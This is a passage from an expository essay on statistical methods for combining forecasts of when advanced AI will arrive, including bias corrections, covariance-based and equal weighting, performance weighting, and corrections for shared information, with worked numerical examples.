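5. Pool the groups' dates, giving less weight to groups with large errors and to groups that repeat another group's errors.

In *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986), Clemen and Winkler suggested something like the first step, treating forecasters as interchangeable only within a type, such as economic models or human judges. Without this step, a lab could pull the pooled date towards its own view just by getting more employees to answer the poll.

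The median is often a safer average than the mean. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts and found that their average percentage error never stabilized as more forecasts were added, because enormous errors kept appearing. If 19 people say 2040 and one says 2500, the mean is 2063 but the median is 2040.

### Three sources

Suppose a large group of lab staff give an average date of 2033, and the reader thinks they lean five years early. Their corrected date is 2038. To find its uncertainty, suppose that one employee's forecast has a typical error of 13 years. Averaging removes only the private part of this. On Cooke's 40 panels, the experts' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, judging by where the truth fell within each expert's stated range. At that correlation, the shared error is 13 × √0.39, or about 8 years. The correction is a guess too, and could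 easily be wrong by six years. The corrected date therefore has a typical error of √(8² + 6²) = 10 years. (People at one company probably share more of their errors than experts on such panels do, so the 8 may be too low.)

Outside forecasters give an average date of 2050. The reader moves this three years earlier, to 2047, because such groups have recently underestimated AI progress. The adjusted estimate has a typical error of 12 years.

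The third source, a report that an AI company paid for, gives 2028. The reader corrects this by eight years, to 2036, but doesn't know how hard the company pressed the writers, so the correction could easily be wrong by 16 years. Combined with an ordinary error of 12 years, the total error is √(12² + 16²) = 20 years.

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to set these corrections for medical studies. Assessors judge how far each of a study's flaws has probably moved its result, and how unsure they are. The analyst then shifts the result by the expected bias and widens its uncertainty before combining it with other studies. The same could be done for the lab staff. Suppose three assessors put the staff's lean at one, five and nine years, each give or take five. The average is five years. The variance is 25 from the assessors' own uncertainty plus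 about 11 from their disagreement, or about 36 in total, and the square root of that is the six years of uncertainty used above.

Eliciting biases in this way lets other people see and dispute the guesses, but it doesn't make the guesses better informed. Medical assessors can draw on research into how much a missing control group or poor blinding tends to affect results, but nobody has measured how far a stake in an AI company shifts a forecast.

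### The covariance rule

If the three sources' errors are independent, each source's weight is proportional to one over its variance. The weights are 1/100 for the staff, 1/144 for the outside forecasters and 1/400 for the report, or about 51%, 36% and 13% of the total. The pooled date is 2041, with a typical error of 7.2 years.

But the errors are probably not independent. The company that paid for the report presumably gave its writers the same internal results and the same outlook that its staff have. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model for pooling sources whose errors depend on one another. It needs a square table of the errors, called the covariance matrix. If the report's errors correlate at 0.6 with the staff's, and the outside forecasters' errors are independent of both, the table is:

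| | Lab staff | Outside forecasters | Sponsor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 100 | 0 | 120 |
| Outside forecasters | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| Sponsor's report | 120 | 0 | 400 |

The numbers on the diagonal are each source's own error variance, and the others measure the error that two sources share. The 120 is the correlation multiplied by the two typical errors, 0.6 × 10 × 20. Clemen and Winkler write the rule for the weights as

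weights = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**),

where Σ is the table, Σ⁻¹ is its inverse and **1** is a column of ones. In words, add up each row of the inverse, then scale the three totals so that they sum to 100%.

The rule gives the weights at which every source's error has the same covariance with the pooled date's error. If one source's covariance were lower, shifting a little weight to it would make the pooled date more accurate. When the sources share no error, each source's weight is proportional to one over the variance of its error.

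Here the weights are about 64% for the staff, 41% for the outside forecasters and −5% for the report. The pooled date is 2041.7, with a typical error of 7.65 years. Dropping the report changes the date by only three weeks and raises the typical error to 7.68 years. So the report adds almost nothing, although it would have had 13% of the weight if its errors had been independent.

The report's negative weight makes sense because the report tends to exaggerate the staff's error. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain that the worse of two forecasts gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. For the staff and the report, that ratio is 10 / 20 = 0.5. If the report repeated the staff's error and added some unrelated error, the correlation would be exactly 0.5, and the report would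 deserve no weight. At 0.6, when the staff are one year too early, the report is on average 1.2 years too early. So if the report gives an earlier date than the staff do, this is a faint sign that the staff are too early, and the pooled date should move slightly later.

### Which guess matters most

The reader guessed both the five-year correction and the correlation of 0.6. The next table shows the pooled date for other guesses:

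| Correction to lab staff's 2033 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2033) | 2038.4 | 2038.8 | 2038.5 | 2035.6 |
| 5 years (2038) | 2041.0 | 2041.5 | 2041.7 | 2041.3 |
| 10 years (2043) | 2043.5 | 2044.2 | 2044.9 | 2047.0 |

The correction matters much more than the correlation. With a five-year correction, no correlation in the table moves the pooled date by as much as a year, while changing the correction by five years usually moves it by about three years. The next most important guess is the uncertainty of the staff's date. If the reader leaves out the report and doubles that uncertainty to 20 years, the pooled date moves from 2041.7 to 2044.6.

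Winkler found that the pooled result is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. In this example, dependence mostly affects the uncertainty. The table assumes no correlation between the errors of lab staff and outside forecasters, but both groups read many of the same published test results, so they presumably share some error. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the pooled date without the report moves only to 2040.9, but its typical error grows from 7.7 to 9.3 years. A reader who assumes independence would therefore be too confident in the date. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, found the same problem in real data. When they combined the estimates of 85 people on 180 questions, the methods that assumed independence were overconfident and less accurate than one that modelled the correlations.

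The last column of the table calls for caution, because its weights work only if the reader knows the correlation and both typical errors almost exactly. At a correlation of 0.9, the rule gives the staff 114% of the weight and the report −41%, and the typical error appears to fall to 6.3 years. So a report that shares nearly all of the staff's errors seems to make the reader better informed than no report would. In theory it does, because the reader could infer a good deal about the staff's error from the difference between the two dates.

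### Why equal weights often do well

Clemen and Winkler tested the covariance rule on quarterly forecasts of American economic growth by four leading economic models between 1971 and 1982. The models' errors correlated at between 0.82 and 0.96. They estimated the rule's weights from the models' errors over the previous 20 quarters. A simple average of the forecasts had a squared error 17.6% smaller than the rule's, averaged over eight kinds of forecast. Even relying each time on whichever model had done worst in the previous round beat the rule by 10.6%.

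The estimated weights were very unstable. In one case, they were based on only five quarters of data. The four models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%, but the rule gave one model a weight of 336% and another −236%, producing a pooled forecast of −9.0%.

When two forecasts are about equally accurate and almost always wrong together, a small change in their estimated correlation can flip the weights. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, later named this instability as an important reason why weights that account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that the usual argument for optimal weights treats them as fixed, although in practice someone has to estimate them.

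Equal weights need no estimates, and they often lose little accuracy even when they are clearly wrong. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) gives an example with three equally accurate sources, two of which share an origin and correlate at 0.9. Equal weights nearly count one source twice, yet switching to the best weights reduces the variance of the result by only 8.7%, which makes the typical error about 4% smaller.

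Equal weights make more sense for groups than for individuals, after the first step has combined the employees into one group. If every person counted equally, a hundred employees would outweigh one equally good outsider. Equal weights also work best when the sources are about equally good. In the worked example, giving each source a third of the weight produces a typical error of 9.9 years, because it puts too much weight on the report. Leaving out the report and averaging the other two gives 2042.5 with a typical error of 7.8 years, hardly worse than the full rule's 7.65.

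The simplest compromise between the two approaches is to replace any negative weight with zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that this tends to improve the pooled forecast by making the weights more stable, although zero is rarely the best cut-off. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that forbidding negative weights has much the same effect as assuming smaller covariances than the data show. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* keeps the differences in skill but uses one common correlation for every pair of experts, and this did better than the alternatives on economic forecasts with little history. Timelines have no history at all, so a reader loses very little by using one cautious correlation throughout.

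### Weights from test questions

An analyst who doubts that all the sources are equally good could test them. In Roger Cooke's method, experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and the same chance that it is above the high one. If the expert judges this well, about one answer in 20 should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. The analyst scores how closely the expert's results match this pattern and how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose ranges are too inaccurate get no weight.

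Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 such studies, with 530 experts. They set the weights using most of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49.

Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The experts' middle figures averaged 533, but when the analysts combined the full ranges and took the middle of the result, they came close to 200 whether they weighted the experts equally or by performance. Across all the studies, averaging the middle figures gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance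 weights. By this measure, performance weights improved accuracy only by a further factor of about 1.13.

Forecasters' ranges also affect how their dates should be combined. Suppose Maria is almost sure that advanced AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and a sceptic is almost sure it will arrive between 2058 and 2062. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2043 to 2047, which both think very unlikely. Giving their forecasts equal weight and averaging the probabilities gives about an even chance of a date near 2030 or one near 2060. The covariance rule also produces a single central date, which is reasonable for groups at 2038 and 2047 whose ranges overlap widely, but would be misleading for Maria and the sceptic.

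The tests need many questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a warning by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert's ranges are accurate, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts would take 1,546 judgments. With few questions, very few people can receive most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. The residents expected fewer patients to die within 30 days than the group did, which lowered the pooled estimates.

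Questions whose answers share a common cause give less information about an expert's accuracy than the same number of independent questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three studies, sets of 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, the usual calibration test failed up to 68% of experts whose ranges were accurate, instead of the intended 5%. This would be a serious problem for AI forecasting, where one surge in language model progress can push almost every test score above what forecasters expected, and an expert could lose nearly all their weight because of it.

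Performance weighting also treats a consistent lean as incompetence. The sceptic whose dates were all exactly seven years late would get almost no weight, although that lean is easy to correct. Performance weighting could also easily miss a sponsor's influence. A sponsor has no reason to care how an expert answers a test question about ground beef, so an expert could earn a high weight on the test questions and then slant the one answer the sponsor cares about.

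### Guessing the average

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, offer a way to correct for shared information without past forecasts. Each person gives their own estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's. Someone who knows only what everybody knows will give the same number twice, while someone with private evidence will move their own estimate further towards it than their guess about the others, who haven't seen it. The gap between the average estimate and the average guess therefore shows which way the private evidence points.

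In the earlier example, the hundred forecasters' dates averaged 2035 because a published result suggested 2040 and their private experiments averaged 2030. A forecaster whose experiment suggested 2030 would expect advanced AI in 2035, and would also expect other people's experiments to average 2035. That forecaster would therefore expect the others' dates to average 2037.5, halfway between 2035 and the published 2040. The forecasters' own average is 2.5 years earlier than their guess about the others, and Palley and Soll's simplest correction moves it another 2.5 years earlier, to 2032.5.

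Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for moving the crowd's estimate by twice the gap, which gives 2030, the right answer here. In Rilling's model, this is the largest correction that is never worse, on average, than leaving a large crowd's estimate alone. It beat the simple average in each of twelve experiments on things like calories, grocery prices and biased coins, though not significantly in two of them.

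This is promising for lab staff because it doesn't require the shared result to be public. An outsider who hasn't seen a lab's internal tests could still tell from the gap that the staff were all relying on the same thing, and roughly how to adjust for it. However, the method did less well when the better-informed people had all seen the same extra evidence. In a coin experiment of that kind, Rilling's correction reduced the typical error by about 8%, compared with about 27% when each informed person had their own evidence.

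It also can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If everyone at a company predicts a date five years too early and expects colleagues to do the same, the gap between the averages doesn't change, so the corrected date is still five years too early.

Self-selection could even make the correction move the estimate in the wrong direction. The AI experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* guessed that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. The simple correction would raise the 50% to 68%, and Rilling's would raise it to 86%. That might be sensible if the respondents had evidence their colleagues lacked. But if the survey mostly attracted people who already expected short timelines, and they were guessing what the whole field thought, the 32% may have been a good guess about the field. The correction would then increase the bias from self-selection.

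### Objections to discounting

The first complaint about these discounts is that people choose them to suit themselves. The worry is fair, because even without the sponsor's report, the worked example can give dates nine years apart under assumptions that aren't absurd. A reader who hopes for an early date can leave the lab staff's 2033 uncorrected, assume a typical error of eight years, and get a pooled date of 2037. A reader who prefers a late date can add ten years to the staff's estimate, assume a typical error of 20 years, and get 2046.

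A reader who refuses to discount a source has still chosen a correction, which is zero. Readers can make the choice more honestly by setting the correction before they see the forecasts, or by having several assessors who disagree about AI set it. They can also ask what correction they would have applied if the same people had forecast 2060. If they would have accepted that date unadjusted, they are discounting the forecast because of its answer rather than its source. Publishing a table of results for different corrections lets readers who disagree use their own.

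The five steps adjust the staff's forecast more than once, but each adjustment has a different purpose. The correction removes the expected lean, and the wider uncertainty allows for the correction being wrong. This answers another complaint, that discounters count the same bias twice. Halving the staff's weight for bias after these adjustments would be double counting. It would cut the weight from 59% to 30% and move the pooled date from 2041.7 to 2044.3 for no new reason. A reader would also double count by adding five years to correct a five-year lean measured from the staff's past forecasts, then five more for self-selection and another five for their shares, because the past errors already include the effects of both.

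A reader can also discount the staff twice in a less obvious way, by using the outside forecasters to measure the staff's lean. The staff say 2033 and the corrected outside date is 2047. If the reader treats the whole 14-year gap as bias, the staff's date also becomes 2047, and pooling it with the outsiders' date changes nothing. This discards whatever the staff knew, just as statisticians discarded the researchers' knowledge when they treated all of the researchers' allegiance as bias. The reader should therefore estimate the lean from evidence other than the disagreement they are trying to settle.

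The most fundamental objection is that we should judge arguments, not the people who make them. This seems right when a reader can check the argument. If the staff's date rests on a trend line, and the reader finds that the line uses the wrong data, the date deserves no weight, however honest the staff are. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* develops a similar idea into a method for pooling opinions. The method combines people's evidence instead of only their stated probabilities, so that evidence they share needn't be counted several times.

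But much of the basis for a forecast is private information or judgment that nobody can write down. Readers also have biases, and they make mistakes that a specialist would not. A reader who works through all the published arguments has in effect produced one more forecast, which should go into the pool on the same terms as the rest. Suppose they conclude that 2050 is most likely, with a typical error of 20 years because they are new to the subject. If their errors are independent of everyone else's, their forecast gets 13% of the weight and moves the pooled date from 2041.7 to 2042.8.
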